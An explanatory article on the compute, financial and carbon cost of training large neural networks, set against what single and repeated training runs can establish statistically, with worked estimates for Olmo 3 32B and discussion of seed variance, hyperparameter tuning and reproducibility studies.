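# Is the knowledge gained from training large neural networks worth the compute?

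## What a training run costs and what it can establish

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters, and training sets those values. A computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. For a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the right answer is the token that comes next. Current models have billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens, which takes weeks on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips.

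Compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer performs for a task. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, or in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the usual chip for training. Compute costs money, and generating the electricity for it usually emits carbon dioxide. A large run can cost millions of dollars, and its developers often carry it out only once, so nobody knows how much the result depended on chance. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether such runs are worth their price. The answer depends on what a run costs and what one run can show. The cost is easier to determine, mostly by careful counting.

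### Seeds, hyperparameters and the final run

Before training a network, developers choose its hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the number of examples in each batch, and how far each correction moves the weights (the learning rate). Theory gives only rough guidance about good values, so developers train with several and compare the results.

Training also involves chance. The weights start at random values, and the computer shuffles the training data into a random order. Both come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but is always the same for a given starting number, called the seed (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, 2024). Changing the seed leads to different trained weights, and usually to somewhat different test scores.

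The final run is the one that produces the released model. Development compute is everything used before it, including tuning, comparisons between data sets, crashed runs and ideas that lead nowhere. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released this family of language models in 2025 together with the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team worked out a recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to one of 32 billion. The larger model went through pretraining, the long first stage on general data, and then post-training, the later stages that shape its behaviour. Development and the final run are harder to separate in post-training. At one stage the team trained four versions in parallel with different learning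 rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, because the only way to find the best rate was to try several.

### The two papers of 2019

The present debate goes back to two papers that appeared a month apart. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the carbon emissions and financial cost of training the language-processing models of the time. They ran each model for up to a day on their own graphics cards, sampled the power draw, and scaled it up by the training times that the original developers had reported. They estimated that training BERT base, a widely used language model with 110 million parameters, emitted 1,438 pounds (about 650 kg) of carbon dioxide and cost between $3,751 and $12,571 in rented computing. Their largest emissions estimate, for an automated search over network designs, roughly equalled the lifetime emissions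 of five cars.

Their case study has held up better than the car comparison. It drew on the complete logs of an earlier project, led by Strubell, to develop a program that analyses sentence structure. Training the program once took 120 GPU-hours, which would have cost $52 to $175 to rent. Tuning it for a new data set took an estimated 24 runs, or $1,238 to $4,205. The whole project used 4,789 jobs over 172 days, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running continuously. At the same rates it would have cost $103,000 to $350,000, about two thousand times as much as training the published model once. Strubell and colleagues asked authors to report training time and sensitivity to hyperparameters. They also asked governments to fund shared computers for academics, arguing that researchers with good ideas but no hardware would otherwise have to work on something else.

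*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms Red AI and Green AI. Red AI is research that seeks record accuracy through massive computing power. Green AI is research that yields new results without using more computation, and ideally while using less. Schwartz and colleagues wanted reviewers to judge papers on efficiency as well as accuracy. To show that this was not happening, they took a small sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted what each claimed as its main contribution. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the papers from one conference, 80% from another and 75% from the third.

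*Green AI* objected specifically to diminishing returns. In the image-recognition results it reproduced, accuracy rose linearly while the number of training examples grew exponentially, so each further point of accuracy required a multiple of the examples needed for the point before. The paper called Red AI valuable but objected that it had become too dominant. A 2025 systematic review, also titled *Green AI*, found that the earlier paper's definition of the term was still widely cited.

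### The cost relation and its missing term

Schwartz and colleagues summed up the cost of producing a result, R, in one line:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

The compute needed to produce a result is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the compute used to process a single example, D is the size of the training set, and H is the number of times the developers train a model on the way to the result. Doubling all three raises the total eightfold. Schwartz and colleagues called this a simplification, since some hyperparameter settings increase the compute per example and the formula ignores how many times training passes over the same data. The formula also treats every experiment as equally large. Most development runs are smaller than the final one, so H makes more sense as the number of final-size runs that would use the same total compute than as a count of all runs.

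For language models, E and D reduce to a rule of thumb. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on Olmo 3's predecessor, puts the compute of pretraining at about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to produce the output and roughly four to work out the corrections. Developers of open models usually publish their parameter and token counts, so outsiders can use this formula to estimate the compute of the final runs.

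No such shortcut exists for H, the number of hyperparameter experiments, which papers often underreport, as Schwartz and colleagues noted. They cited a Google search over designs that trained more than 12,800 networks and a DeepMind study that tested 1,500 hyperparameter settings for a single type of language model. Some papers do disclose this work. *LinMix* (2026), on choosing the mixture of training data, lists about 34,000 GPU-hours of reported experiments and estimates about 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs. Unreported work took up a larger share of the compute in *OpenMHC* (2026), a smaller project on models of data from wearable devices. Its reported experiments took about 400 GPU-hours, plus up to 1,000 for fine-tuning one group of models, while hyperparameter sweeps and exploratory work left out of the results took about 2,200.

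Companies show the same pattern at a much larger scale. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The spending totals also cover basic research and unreleased models, so they are broader than H for any one model, and the error bars are wide. Olmo 3's developers metered their own machines and measured a similar split, with development taking 82.2% of GPU-hours. The cost of a final run alone therefore probably understates the full cost of producing a model by a factor of four to ten.

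### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu turn an operation count into money like this:

Cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak chip speed is the manufacturer's specified maximum number of operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip sustains, which is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For the chips in their sample, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a utilisation between 0.15 and 0.35 for pretraining, and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour.

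The pretraining of Olmo 3 32B is a good test of the cost formula because the actual number of GPU-hours is public. At six operations per parameter per token, training 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimated cost is $1.3 million at the cheap ends of the utilisation and price ranges and $5.9 million at the expensive ends. Ordinary uncertainty about these two inputs therefore leaves a more than fourfold spread, even with a known operation count.

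The actual figure was 1,050,287 GPU-hours, according to Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, or $2.1 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Applying the formula in reverse to those hours gives an overall utilisation of about 28%, well within Denain and Wu's range. Ettinger and colleagues report 41% for the same model. Both numbers can be right, because 41% describes the machines at full speed, while the hours include crashes, restarts and slow patches, and the rule of six leaves out some of the arithmetic. An outsider who used the published 41% in the formula would have predicted about 720,000 GPU-hours, about 30% too low.

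The estimated cost also depends on which stages of the work are counted. Ettinger and colleagues give $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter model, at the same $2 rate, because they count all 56 days that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs spent on it, including post-training and evaluation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to train their own models, lists that figure beside Olmo 3.1, a later version, but the figure excludes the extra 21 days on 224 GPUs used to produce Olmo 3.1 from Olmo 3.

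### From electricity to carbon

Emissions follow from three quantities:

Emissions = energy used by the computing equipment × PUE × carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add a fifth. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Morrison and colleagues measured only the GPUs' power, so they also multiplied by 1.74 to account for everything else in the server room, such as ordinary processors and networking.

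| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining only | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | from the project's records | 1,050,287 GPU-hours |
| Rental cost | × $2 an hour (assumed) | $2.1 million |
| Electricity at the GPUs | × about 649 watts | 681 MWh |
| Electricity for the data centre | × 1.74 × PUE of 1.2 | 1,423 MWh |
| Carbon dioxide | × 0.332 kg per kWh | 472 tonnes |

The 1,423 MWh already includes the overhead, so multiplying it by PUE again would count the cooling twice. Meters at the GPUs recorded slightly less than half of it, and multipliers account for the rest. The PUE and the carbon intensity came from the data centre's operator and the local power company, but the 1.74 multiplier is a general estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, and any error in it changes the tonnage proportionally. Embodied emissions, from making the chips, would add roughly 14 tonnes, at a rate that Morrison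 and colleagues call a rough approximation because manufacturers do not publish the data.

Location affects a training run's emissions about as much as anything the developers did. Strubell and colleagues used a PUE of 1.58, the world average in 2018, and the average emissions of the American grid at the time, 0.954 pounds (0.433 kg) per kilowatt-hour. Under those conditions, training the identical model on the same GPUs at the same power would have emitted about 810 tonnes instead of 472. Schwartz and colleagues therefore preferred to compare papers by operation counts, which do not change with the power station but also do not measure emissions.

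### Rerunning, repeating and confirming

People use "reproducing a result" to describe several checks that establish very different things. Suppose a team trains two kinds of network and reports that one is better. Another team could rerun the same code with the same seed to see whether it gets the same numbers. It could repeat the training with new seeds to see whether the same kind of network is still better. Or it could test whether the claim holds for other data or a larger network.

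Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, distinguish three kinds of reproducibility, using terms from earlier work on scientific method. Methods reproducibility means that reusing the original code gives the same results. Results reproducibility means that a reimplementation gives statistically similar values, which requires knowing how much the values vary by chance. Inferential reproducibility means that a different experimental setup leads to the same conclusion. The title refers to the fact that fixing the random seed makes a rerun match but hides the variation that would have shown the finding to be fragile. When the researchers retrained eight kinds of image classifier on handwritten digits with different random starting weights, the classifiers' ranking changed greatly between trials. The ranking was more stable on a harder set of photographs,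 though finding that out required retraining.

Even repeating a training run exactly can produce a different result. Semmelrock and colleagues attribute this to GPUs, which do many operations in parallel and do not always finish them in the same order, and to differences in chip type or software version. Programmers can force identical results by replacing the operations responsible, but this slows training.

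Papers use "reproducible" in different senses, so a reader should check what each one means by it. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 papers on the subject and found eight different concerns under the one label. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, point out that some authors swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". They also argue that simply rerunning an experiment adds little trust, even when outsiders do it, because the rerun repeats any mistake in the original. Where checks conflict, they would give precedence to the one that deliberately changed more of the experiment.

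That ranking is a problem for large models because the stronger checks all require training again. According to *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021), strong evidence that one method beats another would ideally include many trials that vary the data sample, the starting weights and the hyperparameters. Each trial adds one unit of H in the cost relation. For a small image classifier, that takes an afternoon. For Olmo 3 32B, one extra seed adds $2.1 million and 472 tonnes for pretraining alone. Desai and colleagues describe full retraining of such models as often infeasible, so researchers test the released model or rebuild parts of it instead.

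### Knowledge about learning, and a model to use

Bouthillier and colleagues distinguish a model, meaning a type of network together with its training procedure, from an instance, which is one particular set of trained weights. People who want to use a network care about the instance, while scientists want to understand the model and train instances only to study it.

A company that sells access to a language model, or a hospital that runs one, needs a set of weights that works well. It can test the weights it has, and if they do well, it makes no practical difference that another seed might have done worse. A single run is weaker evidence for a claim about how learning works. For example, Olmo 3 Base 32B scored 61.9 on its developers' set of mathematics tests, while Marin 32B, another fully open model of the same size, scored 49.3. The scores show that Olmo's weights did better on these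 tests, but they are much weaker evidence that its recipe is better by that margin, because they come from one final run of each recipe and the recipes differ in many ways.

A single run is good evidence for one kind of general claim, that something is possible. If one network performs a task, then a network can perform it, even if runs with other seeds would have failed. Denain and Wu mention this as one way competitors catch up cheaply, since they can focus their own efforts on something once they learn that it works.

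The two yields also tend to come from different parts of the budget. For Olmo 3, the team ran most of its comparisons, changing one ingredient and observing the effect, on small models during development. The 32-billion-parameter run then used the resulting recipe to produce the weights that people download. It also provided a single test of one scientific prediction, that choices made on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer would still work at 32 billion.

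## The statistics of repeated training and its price

To find out how much of Olmo 3 32B's 12.6-point lead over Marin 32B in mathematics was luck, developers would have to train with each recipe several times and compare the average scores. They can use standard statistics to calculate how many runs they need if they know how much scores vary from run to run.

### How many runs a claim needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of a recipe's score across seeds, the usual measure of run-to-run variance. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two thirds of the runs land within σ of the true average. Good and bad luck partly cancel when researchers average k independent runs. The standard error of that average, meaning its typical distance from the truth, is

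σ / √k

Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many runs.

A comparison involves two averages, one for each arm of the experiment, and both contain errors. With n runs in each arm, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means that it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, since noise pushes the measured value down as often as up. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference that is really there. For 90% power, the true difference has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger. Setting the true difference, Δ, equal to 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

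n ≈ 2 × (z_α/2 + z_β)² × σ² ÷ Δ²

Here z_α/2 = 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and z_β = 1.28 sets the power. With these values, the formula simplifies to about 21 × (σ/Δ)².

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, applied the formula to their fine-tuning (further training) of an existing 35-billion-parameter model, where they estimated σ at 4.4 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 6.3 points, the largest they had measured, would take about 11 seeds per arm. Detecting a gain of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not afford either experiment. By the same formula, a one-point gain would take 407.

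The weak input is σ, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated from only three runs. Those runs place it somewhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points. Since n grows with the square of σ, the number of seeds needed for the 6.3-point gain could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. They also thought the spread looked more like an occasional failed run than even noise, in which case the bell curve describes it poorly.

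### Three seeds and wide intervals

Many papers that do repeat their training use three seeds. The difficulty is that the researchers have to estimate σ from the same three scores, which may lie close together by luck. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for student researchers, gives the standard correction. The 95% confidence interval for the average of n runs is

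average ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the observed scores and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. With many runs t is close to 1.96. With ten runs it is 2.26, and with three it is 4.30. If s is 4.4 points, ten runs give an interval of about ±3.1 points and three runs give ±10.9. Krishnamachari recommends at least 10 seeds and considers 30 comfortable.

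Three seeds can be enough when the effect is much larger than the noise. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model design that separates predicting the next token from storing information for later ones. They trained four designs at 131 million parameters, with three seeds each, and compared their prediction error (loss) on held-out text. The new design's loss was 0.0495 lower than the standard design's and 0.0153 lower than the closest rival's. Even the smaller gap was more than five times the run-to-run standard deviation implied by their statistical test, and it was significant despite the 4.30 multiplier.

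Loss is a smooth average over many tokens, and it often varies less between runs than a score on a set of test questions. Monea and colleagues also report that their design raises accuracy on questions by 2 to 3 percentage points, but their seed check did not cover that claim. The check also left out the larger models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, because repeating every size would have been "computationally prohibitive".

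### The price at 32 billion parameters

Comparing two recipes with five seeds each at the size of Olmo 3 32B takes ten pretraining runs, or about 10.5 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $21 million, and the experiment can reliably detect only differences of a little more than 2σ or larger. The table extends the calculation to smaller differences. The σ for pretraining Olmo 3 32B is unknown, so the table uses the σ of 4.4 points from fine-tuning a different model. Its lower rows therefore show how quickly the price rises, but they don't estimate the cost of an actual experiment.

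| True difference, if σ = 4.4 points | Seeds per arm | Total runs | GPU-hours | Rental cost | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 points | 5 | 10 | 10.5 million | $21 million | 4,700 tonnes |
| 6.3 points | 11 | 22 | 23 million | $46 million | 10,400 tonnes |
| 3.2 points | 40 | 80 | 84 million | $168 million | 37,800 tonnes |
| 1.0 point | 407 | 814 | 855 million | $1.7 billion | 384,000 tonnes |

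These counts are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known, and estimating it adds about one run per arm. The counts also apply only when the team tests a single idea. Krishnamachari points out that twenty tests of changes that do nothing will produce, on average, one "significant" result at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For twenty tests, that raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.02, and detecting the 6.3-point gain then takes 19 seeds per arm instead of 11.

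No developer is likely to pay these prices to settle one comparison. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons on small models, which a university can sometimes afford.

### Pairing the seeds

Researchers can reduce the noise without adding runs by giving both recipes the same seeds. For example, the first run of each recipe can use the same order of training data, the second run of each can share another order, and so on. If an order happens to raise both scores, subtracting one score from the other removes the shared effect. If the paired scores have correlation r, the variance of their difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − r), and the number of runs needed falls in proportion. At r = 0.5, detecting the 6.3-point gain takes 6 seeds per recipe instead of 11, and detecting the 3.2-point gain takes 20 instead of 40.

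Nobody knows r in advance, so Krishnamachari advises running a pilot of about ten pairs, measuring the standard deviation s of the differences, and then using

n ≈ ((z_α/2 + z_β) ÷ (Δ/s))²

This works well for experiments that take minutes. At 32 billion parameters, the pilot alone would cost $42 million.

Using the same seed in both programs is often not enough to pair the runs. If one recipe draws an extra random number early on, every later draw shifts, and the two runs train on different data. Krishnamachari, whose running example compares ways of scheduling computer jobs, generates the random workload once and replays it for each method. In training, the equivalent is to fix the data order beforehand and use it for both recipes.

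In their 2021 study of benchmark variance, Bouthillier and colleagues note that shared starting weights mean little when the two networks have different structures. They recommend pairing anyway because they think it does no harm. But with very few runs, pairing can widen the interval. An interval from three pairs uses a multiplier of 4.30, while an interval from two separate groups of three uses 2.78, so pairing narrows the interval only if r is above roughly 0.6. A team can pair its runs with another group's published model only if that group released its code and the exact order of its data.

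### Where the variation comes from

So far σ has been a single number, but a training run is random in several ways at once. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources separately on five tasks:

- classifying small photographs
- outlining the objects in photographs
- judging whether a film review is positive
- judging whether one piece of text follows from another
- predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system

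For each source of variation, they trained with 200 different seeds while holding everything else fixed. The sources included the starting weights, the order of the data, the random distortions that some recipes apply to training images, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. To vary the data, they drew a new training set at random from the pooled examples for each run and tested the network on examples they had not drawn. Finally, they trained 200 times with every seed fixed to measure the remaining noise. On the object-outlining task, they never managed to make the runs match exactly.

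The choice of data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. Researchers who repeat their training often change only the starting weights, so they miss most of the variance.

Hyperparameter tuning was another source of variance. Bouthillier and colleagues ran three common search methods 20 times each, with up to 200 trials per search and the training seeds fixed. Different searches by the same method produced different hyperparameters, which on average caused about as much variance as the starting weights did.

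Much of the variation from the data seems to come from the limited size of the test set. If a model has a probability p of answering each of m independent questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). The standard error is 1.4 percentage points for a model that gets 75% of 1,000 questions right. This formula came close to the variation that Bouthillier and colleagues observed on their three classification tasks. This is encouraging for developers of large models, because adding test questions costs very little compared with adding training runs.

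More questions do not make up for missing runs, however. Krishnamachari uses the term pseudoreplication for counting many measurements of one run as if they were many runs. For example, in *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) developed a way to train language models over slow internet connections. They report 52.38 ± 0.50% for a 7-billion-parameter model on a common-sense test of about 10,000 questions. They trained the model once, and the question-counting formula alone gives 0.50, so the error bar covers luck in the choice of questions but not luck in training.

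The ranking of the sources may also differ for pretraining. Both language tasks in the 2021 study used BERT, and Bouthillier and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained copy because repeating the pretraining would have taken too much time and compute. They randomised only the starting weights of the small final layer. For language models, their finding that starting weights matter less than data therefore applies only to fine-tuning, and they did not measure how much two pretraining runs would differ.

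### One hyperparameter search or many

The ideal way to measure how well a method performs is to repeat the whole procedure, including the tuning. Each of the k measurements then needs its own hyperparameter search of T trials, which takes about k × T training runs in total. A less compute-intensive way is to search once, keep the best settings, and retrain k times with new seeds, which takes about k + T runs. With 100 measurements and 200 trials per search, the first approach takes 20,000 runs and the second takes 300.

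The cheap way has a hidden flaw. A search finds settings that suit the particular data split and seed it used, and they may not suit others as well. Every later run inherits that piece of good or bad luck, so the runs are correlated, and averaging them does not remove what they share. If V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, then

variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V

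As runs accumulate, the V/k part of the variance shrinks, but the rest approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.1, the mean of a hundred runs is about as precise as the mean of nine independent ones, and no number of runs can do better than ten independent ones. Correlation within one arm of a comparison is therefore harmful, but correlation between the two arms helps because subtracting one result from the other cancels the variation they share.

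Fixing more of the random choices therefore makes the average less reliable, even though it looks like careful experimental control. Bouthillier and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how many full, independent repetitions would be as reliable as a hundred runs of the method that uses less compute. When they varied only the starting weights, the hundred runs matched about two repetitions on the task where this worked best. When they varied only the data, the runs matched between 2 and 10, depending on the task. When they varied everything except the hyperparameters, the range was 2 to 100. This last version took no more compute than the others, since a run with a new data order takes as long as a run with the old one.

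A hundred measurements took 1,070 hours with the ideal procedure and 21 hours with the faster one, the 51-fold reduction reported in the paper's abstract. Establishing this took 6.4 GPU-years, or about 56,000 GPU-hours, which is roughly 5% of what pretraining Olmo 3 32B used. The work produced results on how to compare methods in general, although only for small networks.

### How often comparisons go wrong

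Bouthillier and colleagues then estimated how often common ways of comparing two methods lead to the wrong conclusion. They simulated pairs of methods whose scores varied as much as in their experiments, and set the true gap between the methods in each pair. They counted a false positive when a comparison declared a winner between equally good methods, and a false negative when it missed a better method, defined as one that would win at least 75% of paired runs.

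| How researchers compare the methods | Runs of each method | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, fixed threshold | 1 | about 10% | about 75% |
| Averages, fixed threshold | 50 | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | 50 | about 5% | about 30% |

Bouthillier and colleagues set the fixed threshold at a gap of about 2σ to match the average improvement in published results on their tasks. The single-run error rates follow from this threshold. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so when two methods are equally good, a given one will appear to lead by at least 2σ about 8% of the time. A method that wins 75% of paired runs is better by only about 0.95σ, and a single comparison will miss that improvement about 77% of the time.

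Averaging 50 runs made the false negatives worse because the threshold was fixed, as Bouthillier and colleagues point out. Averaging removes most of the noise, so when the true gap is 0.95σ, the measured gap almost never reaches 2σ. An ordinary t-test lowers the threshold as runs accumulate, as the formula for n assumes.

The proposed test measures the share of paired runs in which method A beats method B, and uses resampling to put a confidence interval around that share. The researcher declares A better if the whole interval lies above 50%, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and its upper end is above 75%, which means the advantage could be large enough to matter. The test's error rates stayed reasonable even with the measurement method that uses less compute.

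The test is expensive, though less so than repeating the tuning. Its false-negative rate was 30% with 50 runs of each method. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that, under ideal conditions, reducing the rate to 5% takes 29 runs of each method when the better one wins 75% of the time. If each run cost as much as training Olmo 3 32B, those 58 runs would cost about $122 million. If the better method won only 55% of the time, the test would need more than 700 runs of each.

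Someone choosing between two finished models can skip all these runs, since the only remaining uncertainty is in the test questions.

### More tuning or more seeds

Repeated runs compete for compute with hyperparameter tuning, which can also decide who wins. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting results as a function of the tuning budget. A researcher trains a model with many randomly chosen hyperparameter settings and records the validation scores, meaning scores on data set aside for tuning. From these it is possible to calculate the best score that someone who tried only n settings should expect:

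expected best score = sum over all scores v of v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

P(V ≤ v) is the share of settings that scored v or less. Its nth power is the chance that all n attempts scored v or less, so the bracket is the chance that their best score is v.

Dodge and colleagues used this to compare logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with a convolutional neural network at rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 settings, and the neural network had the higher score for larger budgets. Two teams could therefore correctly report opposite winners if one tried 5 settings and the other 50. Running more seeds would make each team more certain of the result for its own budget, but would not resolve the disagreement.

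Reporting the best of many tuning runs overstates a method's performance, because the best score is partly luck. If 30 hyperparameter settings are equally good, the best of their 30 scores will still be, on average, about 2σ above the true mean. This is as large as the average published improvement on the tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues studied. A team that tries 30 settings of a new method that is no better than the old one, and compares the best result with a single run of the old method, should expect to find a gain of about this size. Tuning both methods equally removes most of this bias, and retraining the winning settings with new seeds exposes it.

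With a fixed budget, a team that spends more runs on tuning has fewer left for repeating each configuration with different seeds. Too little tuning can put one method at a disadvantage, and too few seeds leave noise in the results, so neither can replace the other. Cagnasso and colleagues chose tuning and trained each configuration with a single seed, citing the compute that repeated runs would need. Their search for a 134-million-parameter model covered six values of one learning rate, three of another and three of a momentum setting, or up to 54 combinations. With 54 runs, they could instead have compared two configurations using 27 seeds for each.

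The choice is defensible for a new training method, because nobody knows its best learning rate yet. But the first few extra seeds help the most. Going from one run to five cuts the standard error by more than half and takes four more runs per configuration, so a team could at least repeat the runs behind its main claim.

Cagnasso and colleagues took their noise estimate from earlier work on a closely related method, which found standard deviations of at most 0.011 in the loss across four seeds. With σ = 0.011, two single runs have to differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be significant. When 128 copies of the model trained in parallel, the new method's loss was 0.14 lower than the older one's, far more than noise of that size could explain. With 16 copies it was only 0.02 lower, which could easily be luck. The noise estimate comes from models of 134 million parameters trained with 16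 copies. There is no estimate of σ for the larger models in the same paper, which have 551 million and 7 billion parameters.

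## Experiments that train the same model several times

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on σ, the spread in scores between runs, which researchers can only measure by repeating the training. For language models, they have done this mostly at small sizes. The spread they found ranges from less than 0.1 percentage points to more than ten, depending on the stage of training and on whether the score averages many tests or comes from one.

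### Fifty pretraining runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed public experiments on repeated pretraining. Pythia is a family of open language models with one training run per size, and *PolyPythias* added nine more runs at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. All ten runs of a size used the same code, hyperparameters and 300 billion tokens of English text. They differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the makeup of the batches. At six operations per parameter per token, the 45 new runs took about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP in total, roughly 1% of the pretraining compute of Olmo 3 32B.

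Average accuracy varied little between seeds. The models took eight multiple-choice tests. On four of them, models of every size did no better than guessing, so those four provide no evidence about the effect of the seed. On the other four, larger models generally beat smaller ones, and the ten runs of each size scored about the same, with two exceptions.

Individual answers were much less stable. To compare runs question by question, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

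κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. At the end of training, κ between runs was about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Two runs can have the same score but get different questions right.

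Longer training did not make the runs agree more. κ peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, probably because all the models were still choosing the same wrong default answers. It fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Meanwhile, each model's answers moved closer to its own final ones. The list of questions that a pretrained model can answer would therefore be different with another seed.

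Both exceptions were at 410 million parameters, the largest size. These runs had sudden spikes in training loss, which none of the other 48 had, and their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. If two failures fell at random among the fifty runs, both would be at the largest size only about 4% of the time. Larger models may therefore be less stable, but two cases are too few to establish it. If one run in five fails at this size, a comparison of two recipes with one run each will include at least one failed run 36% of the time.

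Developers can see a spike in the loss curve, but it is harder to tell early how a run will end. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of each checkpoint's weights to sort the checkpoints into five recurring states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order, while the two outlier runs fell back into earlier states and began to deviate long before their scores dropped. However, predicting the final score reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, and stopping a bad run at that point would save at most 16% of its compute.

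Van der Wal and colleagues list the main earlier collections of repeated pretraining runs. For *MultiBERTs* (2022), Sellam and colleagues trained BERT base 25 times with different seeds. Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) released ten runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at two sizes, the larger with 355 million parameters. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained the largest model on the list, with 7 billion parameters, ten times on 210 billion tokens but did not release the checkpoints. Those ten runs together took about 8% as much compute as pretraining Olmo 3 32B.

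### A stable average and an unstable grammar test

PolyPythias measured how much the results of one training recipe vary between seeds. Comparing two recipes also requires knowing whether the difference between them holds when the seed changes. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this at 3 billion parameters, using a warm-up of 500 training steps on strings of interleaved brackets before normal pretraining. Earlier researchers had found that this warm-up helps and suggested that nested brackets prepare a model for the grammar of natural language.

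Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the model with three seeds, each with and without the warm-up. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the average of ten general tests, two of those tests separately, and BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences.

| Effect of the warm-up | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
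| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | +3.6 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | +1.9 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| BLiMP, overall | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| BLiMP, quantifiers only | −8.7 | +3.9 | −0.3 |

Any one of the three seeds would have revealed the average gain. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is about 1.5 to 2.1 points, even with the large multiplier for three runs. For grammar as a whole, the interval is about −1.3 to 1.8 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warm-up helps or harms. A team that ran only the first seed might have reported that the warm-up improves performance on science questions and badly damages the handling of words such as "every" and "some", but neither effect appeared with the other two seeds.

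The reason for the gain is less certain than the gain. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute it to better long-range retrieval, which they measured by the loss on text that repeats an earlier list of words. That loss fell by 0.073 and 0.040 with two seeds but rose by 0.014 with the third. They acknowledge that their explanation rests on results from other data mixtures and kinds of warm-up, which were more consistent but came from only one run each.

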